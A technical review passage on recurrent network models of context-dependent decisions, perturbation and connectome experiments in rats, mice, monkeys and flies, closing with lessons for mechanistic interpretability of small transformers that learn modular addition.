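Mante and colleagues concluded that their trained network turned its selection vector. Later work showed that their method would have led to this conclusion for any network of that kind.

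The problem lies in the choice of variables. The equations can describe a network's state by its activations x or by its firing rates r. Near a fixed point, a small change in the rates is δr = G δx, where G is the diagonal matrix of the units' gains. With J for the recurrent weights and u for the external input, the two linearised equations are

τ dδx/dt = −δx + JG δx + u  
τ dδr/dt = −δr + GJ δr + G u

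The context cue moves the fixed point, which changes the gains. In the equation for the rates, G multiplies both the recurrent weights and the input, so a new context can change either. In the equation for the activations, which Mante and colleagues used, the input is u in both contexts. Δi is therefore always zero, and the method attributes the entire effect of context to the selection vector.

A network of two units shows how much this matters. Let J have rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), let the pulse enter the second unit, and let the cue lower that unit's gain g from 1 to 0. With τ = 1, the activations follow

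dδx₁/dt = g·δx₂  
dδx₂/dt = −δx₂ + pulse

This is the two-variable circuit with a = g, so the mechanism is selection vector modulation. The rates follow

dδr₁/dt = δr₂  
dδr₂/dt = −δr₂ + g·pulse

Now *a* stays at 1 and the input disappears, so the mechanism is indirect input modulation. The network and its behaviour are the same in both descriptions.

Both descriptions are correct. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023) showed in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs) before vs after* that multiplying the first linearised equation by G gives the second, so both describe the same trajectories. *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling* (2023) proves that the equivalence also holds exactly for networks simulated in simple discrete time steps. But only the equation for the firing rates, which are also what electrodes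 measure, can show input modulation. A claim that a circuit uses selection vector modulation is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which variables it refers to.

Networks with rank-one recurrent weights are the clearest case. The earlier derivation showed that their selection vector for the rates can't change direction, yet the 2013 method would classify all of them as using pure selection vector modulation.

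### What training finds and what it misses

Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis with firing rates on 1,000 networks of 100 units, each trained from different random weights. Most lay close to the selection vector corner of the triangle. The 2013 description of trained networks was therefore broadly right, although the method used at the time could not have shown it to be wrong.

The clustering depends partly on how researchers train the networks. When Zhang and colleagues penalised large recurrent weights more strongly, the trained networks had lower-dimensional connections, which are associated with more input modulation.

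To reach the rest of the triangle, Pagan and colleagues engineered networks by taking a trained network, keeping its recurrent weights, and changing only the weights through which the evidence entered. The fixed points and gains stayed the same because they describe the network between pulses, when no evidence is arriving.

Each of the three components of Δ(s · i) is a weighted sum of the input weights. To get pure direct input modulation, for example, the researchers needed input weights that made the other two components zero and gave an irrelevant pulse no lasting effect. These are only three conditions on 100 weights, so many solutions remain. They chose the one that best matched the direction for direct input modulation. By combining such solutions, they could build networks anywhere in the triangle and choose the mechanism for each type of evidence separately.

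The same recurrent connections can therefore support any of the three mechanisms, depending on where the evidence enters. Someone who knew every connection within a decision-making area but not the connections into it couldn't identify its mechanism.

The engineered networks' choices and averaged trajectories resembled the animals' wherever the networks lay in the triangle, even where they used no selection vector modulation. The main support for that mechanism in cortex had been that a trained network resembled the monkeys, and this result removes that support.

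### Rats that judge location or pitch

In the rats' task, each trial began with a cue for one of two contexts. The rat then kept its nose in a central port while two speakers played a 1.3-second train of very short tones, averaging 40 a second. Each tone came from the left or the right and was either low (6.5 kHz) or high (14 kHz). In the location context, the rat had to turn towards the side that had played more tones. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low, so the same sounds could require opposite responses in the two contexts.

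With automated training, most rats learned the task within two to five months. Each context lasted for a block of at least 30 trials, and trained rats adjusted to a new block within about four trials.

The monkeys in the earlier study watched a continuous cloud of dots, and the analysis described each stimulus only by its average strength over the trial. In the rats' task, the tones arrived at random times that the researchers knew exactly, so they could estimate how a single tone affected the neurons even though many tones overlapped.

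They recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats. Five rats had electrodes in the frontal orienting fields, a region that many researchers compare to the monkeys' frontal eye field, and two had them in the medial prefrontal cortex. One rat provided 2,047 of the neurons and another only 54.

When Pagan and colleagues averaged over trials as the monkey study had, the rats' trajectories looked similar to the monkeys'. Irrelevant evidence was clearly visible in the activity. The choice axes for the two contexts were almost parallel. The angle between them averaged 1.6 degrees and did not differ significantly from zero in six of the seven rats. During the sounds, choice-related activity moved along a nearly straight line, and curved away only afterwards. These findings support the assumption that the line attractor points the same way in both contexts.

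### Measuring the effect of a single pulse

Identifying a rat's exact position in the triangle would require knowing its selection vector in each context, which nobody can observe directly. The choice axis is much easier to estimate, so Pagan and colleagues measured how a pulse moves activity along that axis over time.

They modelled each neuron's firing rate as a sum of several parts. Three depended on the rat's choice, the context and the time within the trial. The rest were responses to individual pulses, with separate response shapes for location and frequency evidence in each context. Each shape covered the 0.65 seconds after a pulse. To get the population's response to one pulse, they combined these responses across all of a rat's neurons and projected the result onto the choice axis.

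They then subtracted the response to an irrelevant pulse from the response to a relevant one. This difference should appear at once and stay level if the rat uses direct input modulation, but start near zero and grow if it uses either of the other mechanisms. They summarized the difference by the slope of a fitted straight line, so a slope near zero indicates direct input modulation.

They tested this measure on the engineered networks, where they knew the true mixture. The slope estimated from simulated activity changed steadily with the share of direct input modulation. Many analyses of recordings lack this kind of check on a known circuit, although the networks may have been easier to analyse than a rat's cortex.

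The slopes varied widely between rats, and a rat's slope for location didn't predict its slope for frequency. Similar accuracy therefore came from different ways of selecting the evidence, even within one animal. Averaging across the rats, as studies of a few animals often do, could describe a mixture that none of them uses.

### A prediction about behaviour

Some of this variation could have come from noise or electrode placement. Pagan and colleagues could check this because their theory links the slopes to behaviour.

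Suppose a rat commits to a choice at time T by reading out the position of its neural activity on the choice axis. A pulse at time t then has only T − t to act. With direct input modulation, the context changes the effect of early and late pulses equally. With the slower mechanisms, the difference in a pulse's effect between contexts takes time to develop. If it grows with a time constant of 200 milliseconds, it reaches 95% of its final size 600 milliseconds after the pulse, but only 22% after 50 milliseconds. In a rat that uses these slower mechanisms, an irrelevant pulse just before the decision should therefore sway the choice almost as much as a relevant one.

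The theory therefore predicts that the behavioural difference between contexts, plotted over time, will be a mirror image of the neural one. To measure the behavioural difference, the researchers divided each train of sounds into 26 bins of 50 milliseconds and estimated how strongly the evidence in each bin influenced the rat's choice. They did this separately for each context, subtracted one set of estimates from the other, and again fitted a straight line to the result. These behavioural curves also varied a good deal across 18 rats.

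Across the seven rats with recordings, the neural and behavioural slopes correlated at −0.73 (P < 0.01). The correlation is negative because the curves are mirror images. To avoid a spurious correlation, the researchers estimated the neural slopes from pulses in the first half of the stimulus and the behavioural slopes from pulses in the second half.

This is one of the better tests of a theory in this literature, because the prediction connected two quite different measurements and could easily have failed. Random errors in either measurement would normally weaken a correlation, so the result suggests that much of the variation between the rats was real.

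But the correlation is based on only 14 points, one for each type of evidence in each rat. Even if we treat the two points from each rat as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to −0.9. The correlation was −0.71 for location alone and also for frequency alone, each with P < 0.1, which would miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

The result also supports some parts of the theory more than others. The mirror image requires only that a pulse has the same kind of effect whenever it arrives and that the rat reads its decision from the choice axis. A circuit without a line attractor could meet both conditions. Pagan and colleagues regard the result as support for the whole framework, including the line attractor, though they say in the supplement that the line attractor was their starting hypothesis and that they did not set out to demonstrate it.

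### Two mechanisms with the same slope

Selection vector modulation and indirect input modulation produce the same gradual growth, so the slope can't distinguish them. For a rat with a steep slope, the experiment doesn't show whether context changes the dynamics of the frontal cortex or the signals that reach it. The linear models fitted to the monkey recordings couldn't settle this question either.

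If the neurons' immediate response to a pulse changes with context, that change affects the choice only as far as it points along the average selection vector. Nobody has measured that vector, so finding a change, even a large one, isn't enough to show that it affects the choice.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a sign of selection vector modulation in the neurons' responses. They described each network as a set of routes from the input to the decision. A network with rank-one connections has only a direct route, and the cue can change only how strongly the input enters it. Selection vector modulation needs at least one intermediate step, so that the cue can change the input's later effects without changing its first effect.

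Adding a relay to the two-variable circuit makes this concrete. The variables are now firing rates. The pulse sets x₂ to 1, x₂ drives the relay x₃ with a gain g that depends on context, and x₃ drives the choice x₁:

dx₂/dt = −x₂  
dx₃/dt = −x₃ + g·x₂  
dx₁/dt = x₃

The combination x₁ + g·x₂ + x₃ never changes, so the selection vector for (x₁, x₂, x₃) is (1, g, 1). A pulse into x₂ eventually moves the choice by g. The cue changes the selection vector, but x₂ responds the same way in both contexts. After the pulse, the relay's activity is g·t·e^(−t), which peaks at t = 1 and then fades.

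Zhang and colleagues found responses like this in trained networks. In a network with low-dimensional connections, most units either responded immediately and faded, like x₂, or built up and held their activity, like x₁. In a network with high-dimensional connections, the activity of some units rose and then fell. Their activity-based measure of selection vector modulation is the share of the pulse response made up of such patterns, beyond the sensory and choice signals.

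However, activity unrelated to the task can easily make the measure unreliable. Zhang and colleagues added a second population to each of 75 trained networks. It was about as active as the first but had no connection to it and no influence on the output. The mechanism stayed the same, but the measure no longer tracked it reliably. They think the measure worked in the original networks because nearly all the activity there served the task. Cortex probably contains much activity that doesn't, so a rise-and-fall response in a rat would be suggestive at best.

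In the relay circuit, if g acts on the pulse's entry into x₂ instead of on the relay, the mechanism becomes indirect input modulation, but x₁ and x₃ behave exactly as before. Only x₂ behaves differently, so an experimenter would have to know which neurons correspond to x₂ to tell the two mechanisms apart.

Pagan and colleagues suggest estimating the selection vector from simultaneous recordings of large neural populations, using methods such as LFADS. This could help, but tests by Versteeg and colleagues showed that LFADS can attribute a circuit's own dynamics to outside input. That error would make selection vector modulation look like input modulation.

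### When a level response could mislead

A slope near zero could also mean that recurrent dynamics change with context but act too fast for the analysis to detect. The researchers counted spikes in bins of 20 milliseconds, so a difference that developed within a few milliseconds would look immediate. Pagan and colleagues reply that the measured speeds varied smoothly from rat to rat, which suggests that the dynamics were slow enough to measure in most rats.

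The choice axis might also turn between contexts, as Okazawa and colleagues reported in 2021 for the parietal cortex of monkeys that switched between two tasks. If it turns, the difference between contexts has four components instead of three, because the line attractor's direction can change. Suppose the line points along (1, 0) in one context and along (0, 1) in the other. The same input, (1, 0), immediately moves the activity by 1 along the first line and by 0 along the second. In the rats, the angle between the two axes was only 1.6 degrees, so turning is unlikely to explain their results, but researchers would need to check the angle before using the method in another brain area or task.

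### The open question of early gating

Early gating, the filtering that Mante and colleagues set out to test, is the special case of the theory in which the irrelevant input is zero. It can count as direct or indirect input modulation, depending on the direction of the removed input.

Pagan and colleagues consider both their own recordings and those of Mante and colleagues incompatible with early gating, because both showed irrelevant evidence in the frontal cortex. Input modulation is still possible, because context could remove only the part of the input that lies along the selection vector and leave the rest easy to detect.

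A weaker irrelevant signal doesn't prove gating either. With a selection vector of (1, 1), an input of (0.5, 0.5) moves the choice by 1, while an input of (3, −3), six times as large, doesn't move it. A signal's strength is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the decision unless we know the selection vector. This weakens several arguments on both sides of the debate about the monkeys.

*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (Barbosa, Proville and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence for selection at an early stage. The study analysed recordings from rats that heard a quarter-second sound with two features, its pitch and the side a burst of noise came from. The context determined which feature indicated whether to respond.

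The primary auditory cortex carried both features in both contexts. A decoder trained on trials where a feature was irrelevant still worked when that feature was relevant, so the two contexts shared a sensory axis. A decoder trained on trials where the feature was relevant worked much less well when it was irrelevant. Barbosa and colleagues concluded that relevance adds activity along another direction, which they call the selection axis. The medial prefrontal cortex carried only the relevant feature.

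To explain the selection, they trained a rank-one network on a similar task. It used two groups of units. Each group passed on one feature in one context and had a lower gain in the other context. If the auditory cortex works the same way, each group should fire less before the sound in the context where it passes on its feature, and they found a similar pair of groups there. This is good evidence for gain changes in a sensory area. But the modelling didn't test whether the selection vector turns instead, because a rank-one network can't turn its selection vector.

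The same recordings have been cited on both sides of the debate. Rodgers and DeWeese first published them in 2014, and Pagan and colleagues list that paper among the evidence against early gating and the 2023 reanalysis among the evidence for it. The brain area doesn't explain the disagreement. Two of the rats in the pulse task had electrodes in the same part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the prelimbic area, and Pagan and colleagues found no systematic difference between its signals and those of the frontal orienting fields.

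In the experiment behind the 2022 paper, people judged one of two features of pictures of trees while a scanner measured their brain activity, which represented the irrelevant feature in a relatively compressed form. The error that Flesch and colleagues later identified in the analysis of the monkey recordings doesn't affect this result, because the features and responses were counterbalanced. Their joint note suggests that the results from people and monkeys might differ because of the recording method, the stimuli, the species or the brain area.

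Timing may also matter. The people saw all the evidence at once, and the rats studied by Barbosa and colleagues heard a single short sound. But in the two tasks where irrelevant evidence remained clearly visible in the frontal cortex, the animals had to add up evidence for about a second. Pagan and colleagues think the use of early gating could vary between tasks, between individuals and perhaps within one individual. Recording from the auditory and frontal cortex of the same rats in both kinds of task would test this directly.

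## Perturbation experiments and wiring diagrams

Several mechanisms can fit recordings of undisturbed activity equally well, so researchers have also used light, electric current and distracting stimuli to push a circuit's activity off its usual trajectory, and recorded how it changed afterward.

### What a push can tell apart

Suppose a mouse has decided to lick right and is waiting for the signal. Its neural activity along the choice axis, c, stays at 1 during the wait, and would stay at −1 if the mouse had decided to lick left. A circuit with two discrete attractors (isolated stable states that pull in nearby activity) would produce this pattern, as would a line attractor or a circuit that stores nothing itself and follows a steady input from another brain area.

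| Circuit | Rate of change of c (time in units of τ) | After a push from 1 to 0.4 | After a push from 1 to −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two discrete attractors | c − c³ | Returns to 1 | Moves to −1 |
| Line attractor | 0 | Stays at 0.4 | Stays at −0.2 |
| Steady input of 1 | −c + 1 | Returns to 1 | Returns to 1 |

The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) compares a continuous attractor to flat ground, where a ball stays wherever someone puts it, and two discrete attractors to two valleys.

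The smaller push is enough to identify the line attractor, but it barely distinguishes the other two circuits. One unit of time later, c has recovered to 0.76 with discrete attractors and to 0.78 with the steady input. The larger push distinguishes these two circuits because it carries the one with discrete attractors past the midpoint and reverses the decision. In the input-driven circuit, another area holds the decision, so a local push can't reverse it.

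### Two end points in mouse frontal cortex

Inagaki, Fontolan and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment of this kind in *Discrete attractor dynamics underlies persistent activity in the frontal cortex*. Their mice received an instruction to lick left or right, waited, and licked after a signal. During the wait, activity in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) moved towards one of two end points, one for each direction. The researchers briefly shifted this activity using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. Usually the activity went back to the end point it had been approaching. Occasionally it went to the other one, and the mouse licked the wrong way.

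The persistent firing might have come from mechanisms inside individual neurons rather than from the network. According to the Simons Foundation, the group tested this by recording from inside single cells while injecting current. They saw no slowing of the cells' internal dynamics during the delay and no change in the number of spike bursts.

In some versions of the task, the activity also ramps up during the delay. According to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, this might happen because the state shifts along a continuous attractor, decays towards a discrete one, or follows a discrete attractor driven by an outside input. The review favours the last explanation because the activity either recovered rapidly or switched sides.

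The rival hypotheses came from attractor theory, not from a task-trained network. The results count strongly against a plain line attractor along the choice axis, and against a circuit that merely follows an input the light didn't affect. But they don't show that the attractors are within ALM. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (2022) found that blocking signals from the thalamus completely and persistently eliminated stimulus information in ALM, while blocking signals from the somatosensory cortex reduced it only briefly. If ALM and the thalamus hold the decision together, perturbing ALM would affect the whole loop between them, and the two stable states would belong to that loop.

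In *Attractor dynamics gate cortical information flow during decision-making* (Finkelstein, Fontolan and colleagues, 2021), the perturbation reached motor cortex through the brain's own connections. Mice learned to detect optogenetic stimulation of their somatosensory cortex and to respond after a delay. Further stimulation during the delay served as a distractor, which influenced the mice's choices less the later it came. The activity that late distractors evoked still spread through the cortex at full strength, but choice-related activity in motor cortex had become less sensitive to them.

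To explain this, Finkelstein and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the recorded motor cortex activity and examined how the networks resisted distraction. The two attractors moved apart during the delay. For example, if they start at −1 and 1, a push of 1.2 from one towards the other crosses the midpoint and reverses the decision. After they move to −1.5 and 1.5, the same push doesn't reach the midpoint. Janelia, the research institute that publicised the work, describes this as a barrier between the decisions that a strong enough signal can still overcome.

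These data-fitted models explained the mice's resistance to distraction after the fact. An outside area might also separate the attractors. *Emergence of cortical network motifs for short-term memory during learning* (2023) explored this with networks fitted to 807 ALM neurons from six mice and connected to 128 units that stood for an outside region. Half-second perturbations switched the networks' decisions at rates consistent with the idea that input from the posterior parietal cortex helps to stabilise decisions. However, these perturbations were made only in the fitted networks, whose wiring nobody had checked against that of the mice.

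Discrete attractors may be only part of the mechanism. In the fitted models of *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (2025), the dynamics during the delay are strongly non-normal, so some small disturbances grow before they fade, and the trajectories then settle into one of two attractors. These models combine the stable memories that Inagaki and colleagues found with the kind of amplification that Qian and Pehlevan found in their low-activity memory networks. Pushing activity only along the choice axis would reveal the attractors but could miss the amplification that leads to them.

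### Stimulating monkey motor cortex

The dispute over whether motor cortex generates its own activity or follows instructions also called for a perturbation. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, compared three hypotheses about reaching:

- **A reservoir.** The circuit can generate activity in a great many directions of state space, and any one movement uses only a few. Most pushes should set off complex, long-lasting responses.
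- **A low-dimensional system.** Only activity within a small set of directions shapes what happens next. Pushes along those directions should last, and pushes along all others should fade quickly.
- **Path-following.** Inputs from elsewhere hold the activity to a path, so every push should fade quickly.

All three are consistent with the simple trajectories that researchers record during normal reaches.

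In two macaques, the researchers used light to excite neurons in primary motor and premotor cortex for 200 milliseconds at various moments before and during a reach. They recorded between 205 and 246 neurons around each of four stimulation sites. The light displaced neural activity by more than the largest distance between any two states on its normal trajectories, but the displacement disappeared soon after the light went off and the reaches did not change. The only effect on behaviour was a modest delay in starting when the light excited premotor cortex at the go signal. These results are strong evidence against the idea that these areas work as a reservoir.

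A model could fit normal activity well and still predict these responses poorly. O'Shea and colleagues first fitted a linear dynamical system to the trials without stimulation. It predicted that the displacement would fade slowly, because much of it lay along directions in which activity varied a lot during reaching and normally changed slowly. When they included stimulated trials in the fit, the model could reproduce the fast decay. But it failed again when they shuffled the push across neurons, so it hadn't captured a general reason for the robustness.

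They then built a much larger network of 1,500 to 2,500 units, in which each unit had to be either excitatory or inhibitory and the two influences were balanced. They chose a small subspace at random, with one dimension for every 100 units, and required activity within it to evolve independently of everything outside it. They fitted the network only to trials without stimulation, and it did about as well on these as the linear model. When they then simulated the light as random excitation of excitatory units, the response faded quickly, as it had in the monkeys.

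An example with two populations shows why. Let the state be (E, I), the activity of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and let each step multiply it by a matrix whose rows are both (5, −5). A push of (1, 0), which excites only the excitatory neurons, becomes (5, 5) after one step. Each population's activity is now five times the size of the original push, but their influences cancel, so the next step gives (0, 0).

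Almost any input produces this joint activation, so it accounts for much of the variance in ordinary recordings even though it has little effect on what comes next. The slow dynamics that control the reach lie in other directions. A random push of length 1 has a component of expected length √(1/100) = 0.1 in the small subspace, which explains why the light did not affect the reaches. Like Qian and Pehlevan, O'Shea and colleagues warn against relying on the directions with the most variance.

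The experiments with light couldn't distinguish a low-dimensional system from path-following, since both predict that such a push will fade. The researchers therefore stimulated two other monkeys with electric current, which can visibly deflect the hand. The current also shifted the activity, but in many sessions it drew the states for different reaches closer together too, and this contraction lasted hundreds of milliseconds. Across 12 sessions in primary motor cortex, one of them with light, the amount of contraction accounted for 63% of the variance in how much the hand's velocity changed. The size of the overall shift did not predict the effect on the hand.

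In the most demanding test, the researchers took the state at the end of the electrical stimulation, removed the part that was the same for every reach, and had the network predict the next 200 milliseconds. The network had again learned only from trials without stimulation. In most sessions, its predictions correlated strongly with the recorded recovery and were better than those of a version with scrambled dynamics. If path-following were correct, there should have been no lasting response to predict.

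Some parts of this result count as an advance prediction more than others. The large network was fitted to data, and the researchers designed it after they had seen the fast decay and the failure of the simpler model. But no stimulated trial influenced its connections, and the recovery from electric current was a new kind of data from new animals. The result still supports a low-dimensional system, though that system need not lie entirely in motor cortex. O'Shea and colleagues think the dynamics probably reflect motor cortex and the thalamus working together. Feedback from the arm could also contribute, because a model fitted to normal reaches includes the effects of any loops active during them.

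*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from simulated data and recordings in mice. Generic recurrent networks fitted to ordinary trials poorly predicted the effects of inactivating a brain area, and some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions. It also shows how a fitted network's gradients could be used to identify the few neurons whose stimulation would most change a movement, although so far only in a simulated mouse.

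### Asking monkeys to reverse their own activity

Researchers can use a brain–computer interface to challenge a circuit's dynamics without stimulating the circuit. Electrodes record from motor cortex, a program converts the activity into a cursor position, and the animal moves the cursor by changing its neural activity. Oby, Degenhart and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, used one to test whether monkeys could change the order in which their neural states normally occur.

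They first looked at how the activity moved when monkeys took the cursor from one target to another and back. In a suitably chosen two-dimensional view of state space, the activity took different paths out and back. The researchers then made the cursor follow the activity in this view, so that the monkeys could see its path, and challenged them to run the path in reverse. The monkeys could not do this, and they also failed when challenged to depart from the natural time course in other ways.

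The monkey's motor cortex had just passed through the states on the reversed path, so the difficulty lay in their order. If the order were only a habit, or one of many that the animal could choose at will, feedback and reward should have changed it. The failure would be expected if the connections determine which state can follow which.

Recurrent network models in general had implied this result long before the experiment, but the result doesn't test the solution of any particular trained network. Line attractors, rotations and low-dimensional systems all restrict the order of states, so the result is consistent with all of them. It also doesn't rule out that the restriction comes partly from areas that send signals to motor cortex. *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025), a commentary, describes the finding as showing that these patterns cannot change rapidly. Weeks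 of practice might still change them by changing the connections.

### A line attractor outside cortex

The most direct perturbation of a line attractor in a mammal was done in the hypothalamus, a deep brain region that regulates drives such as aggression and mating. Because the hypothalamus isn't part of cortex, the result can't confirm a line attractor in prefrontal cortex, but the experiment is an example of a convincing test. It also addresses Qian and colleagues' warning about false line attractors, which applied to the earlier evidence for the hypothalamic one.

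In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024), Vinograd, Nair and colleagues found that the same dynamics appear in male mice that merely watch other mice fight. The researchers could therefore keep a mouse's head fixed under a microscope and aim light at individual neurons. They used a model fitted to undisturbed activity to find the cells that contributed to the line. Stimulating those cells moved the activity along the line, where it stayed, and further pulses moved it farther. When they pushed the activity away from the line, it quickly returned.

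A feedforward chain of the kind Qian and colleagues studied would have trouble producing this combination. If someone excites one neuron in such a chain, its activity fades within about τ while the signal passes to the next neuron. A long chain could hold several pulses at once, but in different neurons, and it would eventually lose them all. The repeated pulses are therefore better evidence for a line attractor than the slow decay in the fitted model. A loop through other regions could still help sustain the activity.

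A companion study in female mice, *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024), used light to briefly silence part of the population while the animals moved freely. The activity left the line during the light and then returned to the nearest fixed point, and this happened at several positions along the line. The model predicted this return even though the data used to fit it excluded the stimulation and the 20 seconds afterward. In both studies, a model fitted to undisturbed activity made a testable prediction, but neither model was a task-trained network.

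Even when a circuit has a line attractor, many arrangements of neurons could produce it. In *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014) noted that line attractor models with different strengths of recurrent excitation and inhibition could all explain the existing observations of the brainstem circuit that holds the eyes still between movements. The models differed in how activity relaxed after a disturbance, so the researchers disturbed the circuit in zebrafish with light. Brief pulses left the eyes nearer to their central position, which suggests that activity drifts slowly along the line towards a resting state at the centre.

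### States the brain never visits

Optogenetic or electrical stimulation can push a circuit into a state it would never enter on its own. Neurons may then fire at their limits, or inhibition may rebound in a way that plays no part in normal behaviour. If so, a model that fails to predict the response may still be right about ordinary activity, and a quick return to the normal path may not depend on the mechanism that usually keeps activity there. The optogenetic perturbations in monkey motor cortex are open to this objection because they were larger than the whole range of activity during the task.

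Experiments have to push activity off its normal path to distinguish mechanisms that predict the same path when undisturbed, but researchers can keep the departure small or natural. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* (2021) describes "within-manifold" perturbation, or stimulating a population in patterns that resemble those it produces naturally, as an emerging challenge. It requires controlling many neurons at once, with the right timing. Vinograd and colleagues came close by stimulating the cells that normally carry the signal.

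Sensory perturbations also avoid much of the problem. The sound pulses that Pagan and colleagues played to rats reached the frontal cortex through the ears, and the monkeys with the brain–computer interface produced all of their activity themselves. But sensory perturbations give experimenters less control, because a sound changes activity in many areas on its way to the frontal cortex, and experimenters can't choose which direction it pushes activity there.

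The objection is weakest where a model fitted to ordinary activity also predicts the recovery from an unusual state. O'Shea and colleagues found that their network predicted the recovery from electric current even when the activity had started far from its normal trajectories. An unrelated mechanism that acts only in unusual states would be unlikely to follow the same rules. In cases without such a prediction, such as the switches between end points in ALM, perturbations of several sizes would help to show whether the response changes smoothly as the activity leaves its normal range.

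### Networks built on the fly's wiring diagram

Connections inferred from neural activity can be badly wrong, as they have been in simulated circuits, so the safest way to find the connections is to look at them directly. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually reconstructed from electron microscope images. Such maps of the fruit fly's visual system are detailed enough to build a network from.

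Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the fly's wiring diagram in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. It had 45,669 neurons of 64 cell types in the pathways that detect motion, joined by about 1.5 million connections. The diagram gave the number of synapses between neurons, but not how strong a single synapse was or how fast each neuron responded. The researchers assumed that these properties were the same for all neurons or connections of one type, which left only 734 unknown values. They set these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

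Because different values might solve the task equally well, they trained 50 networks and compared them with measurements from 26 published studies. The networks matched many of the measurements, including which cells respond to brightening and which to darkening. The simulated T4 and T5 cells, the fly's two best-known classes of motion-detecting cells, also developed the right preference for moving stimuli.

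The 50 networks differed, however, in how one subtype of T4 cell responded. The responses fell into distinct groups, and in some networks the cells preferred motion in the opposite direction to the one measured in flies. The group with the correct preference also had the lowest average error on the motion task. More generally, networks that performed the task better tended to have more realistic motion-detecting cells. The researchers could therefore rank the networks before looking at any recordings, which is rarely possible when candidates perform about equally well.

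The comparison is unusually strong because every unit corresponded to an identified type of neuron. A regression that mixes units together could not mask a poor match, as it could when researchers compared networks with entorhinal neurons. The researchers tested the networks against existing measurements, but the networks also gave predictions for cell types that nobody had recorded. The choice of task mattered too, because training the same wiring on a less appropriate task might have produced quite different activity. The researchers had good reason to think that these pathways detect motion.

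### When a connectome is not enough

A map of a circuit's connections is often not enough to predict its activity, despite what the fly result might suggest. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) show this in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They simulated a "teacher" network that stood for the brain and trained a "student" network to match it. The student received all of the teacher's connection weights but had to learn the properties of the individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its input.

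One neuron that excites itself is enough to show how much these properties matter. Its activity follows

τ dx/dt = −x + g·w·x

where w is the strength of the connection, which the map supplies, and g is the neuron's gain, which it doesn't. A disturbance fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − g·w). If w is 0.5 and g is 1, that is 2τ. If g is 1.9, it is 20τ, and the neuron looks like a memory cell. The wiring is identical in both cases.

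In the simulations, students with the teacher's connectome could perform the teacher's task while their neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. Training a student to also reproduce the recorded activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons was often enough for it to predict the activity of the unrecorded ones. The number of recorded neurons required depended mainly on the dimensionality of the teacher's activity, and much less on the size of the network. A few recorded neurons may therefore be enough for a large network if its activity is low-dimensional.

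The connectome was essential to this success. A network of 300 neurons has up to 90,000 recurrent weights, but if these are known and only each neuron's gain and threshold are unknown, just 600 values remain. Without the connectome, a student network could match every recorded neuron and still be wrong about the others. Experimenters can also use Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory to identify the most informative neurons to record.

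These results are consistent with the work on flies. Lappalainen and colleagues had far fewer unknown values per neuron, because neurons of the same type shared them, and they found that their approach works better when connections are sparse, as they are in the fly. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student network used the same kind of equations as its teacher, but a real circuit has features that such equations leave out, including chemical signals that spread beyond individual synapses, so the number of recordings needed in practice could be larger.

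For cortex, the closest thing to the necessary data is the MICrONS consortium's reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, published in 2025. It contains some 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, and the researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons. But the mouse was watching videos during the recordings, not making the kind of decision that most task-trained networks model. Many connections into the block also came from cells outside it, so the map wouldn't fully show where evidence enters. No comparable map exists for the frontal areas of the monkeys and rats in the decision experiments.

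Cortex also lacks some of the regularities that made the fly's visual system practical to model. The fly's visual system repeats the same cell types in column after column across the eye, so a model can use one set of parameter values for hundreds of neurons. Neurons in frontal cortex have mixed selectivity, so it isn't clear that those of one type could share values in the same way. Frontal cortex also has no single well-defined task on which to train a model.

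Combining a wiring map from one animal with recordings from another would also be risky, because the rats that Pagan and colleagues studied appeared to use different mixtures of mechanisms for the same task. A proper test would need both the activity and the wiring of the same frontal cortex, including its inputs, from an animal that had learned the task. Researchers could then fit only the properties that the map does not specify, leave some recorded neurons out of the fit, and check whether the model predicts those neurons' normal activity and their response to a perturbation.

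## What this implies for checking claims about mechanisms inside AI systems

AI researchers already have most of what such a test of frontal cortex would need. They can record every unit in a network on any input and read every weight. They can also set one unit to an exact value, leave everything else alone, and compare the result with the same run without the change. Retraining a small network from new random weights takes little compute.

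Some of the failures in neuroscience therefore can't occur in AI systems. Unrecorded neurons can't create a false line attractor, because there are none, and nobody has to infer the inputs. But researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, want a simpler description of the network, and reading every weight doesn't settle which one is correct. They have run into several other failures known from neuroscience.

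### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. A network learning modular addition receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Much of the work on this task uses p = 59, so there are only 3,481 possible inputs.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo p in *The Clock and the Pizza*. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, represents each input as a list of learned numbers called an embedding. It combines information from different inputs in a step called attention, which gives some inputs more weight than others. After training, the embeddings often lay on circles, with the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k.

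Nanda and colleagues had already explained such a network by an algorithm now known as the clock. It adds the two angles, using the identities

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb  
sin(wa + wb) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

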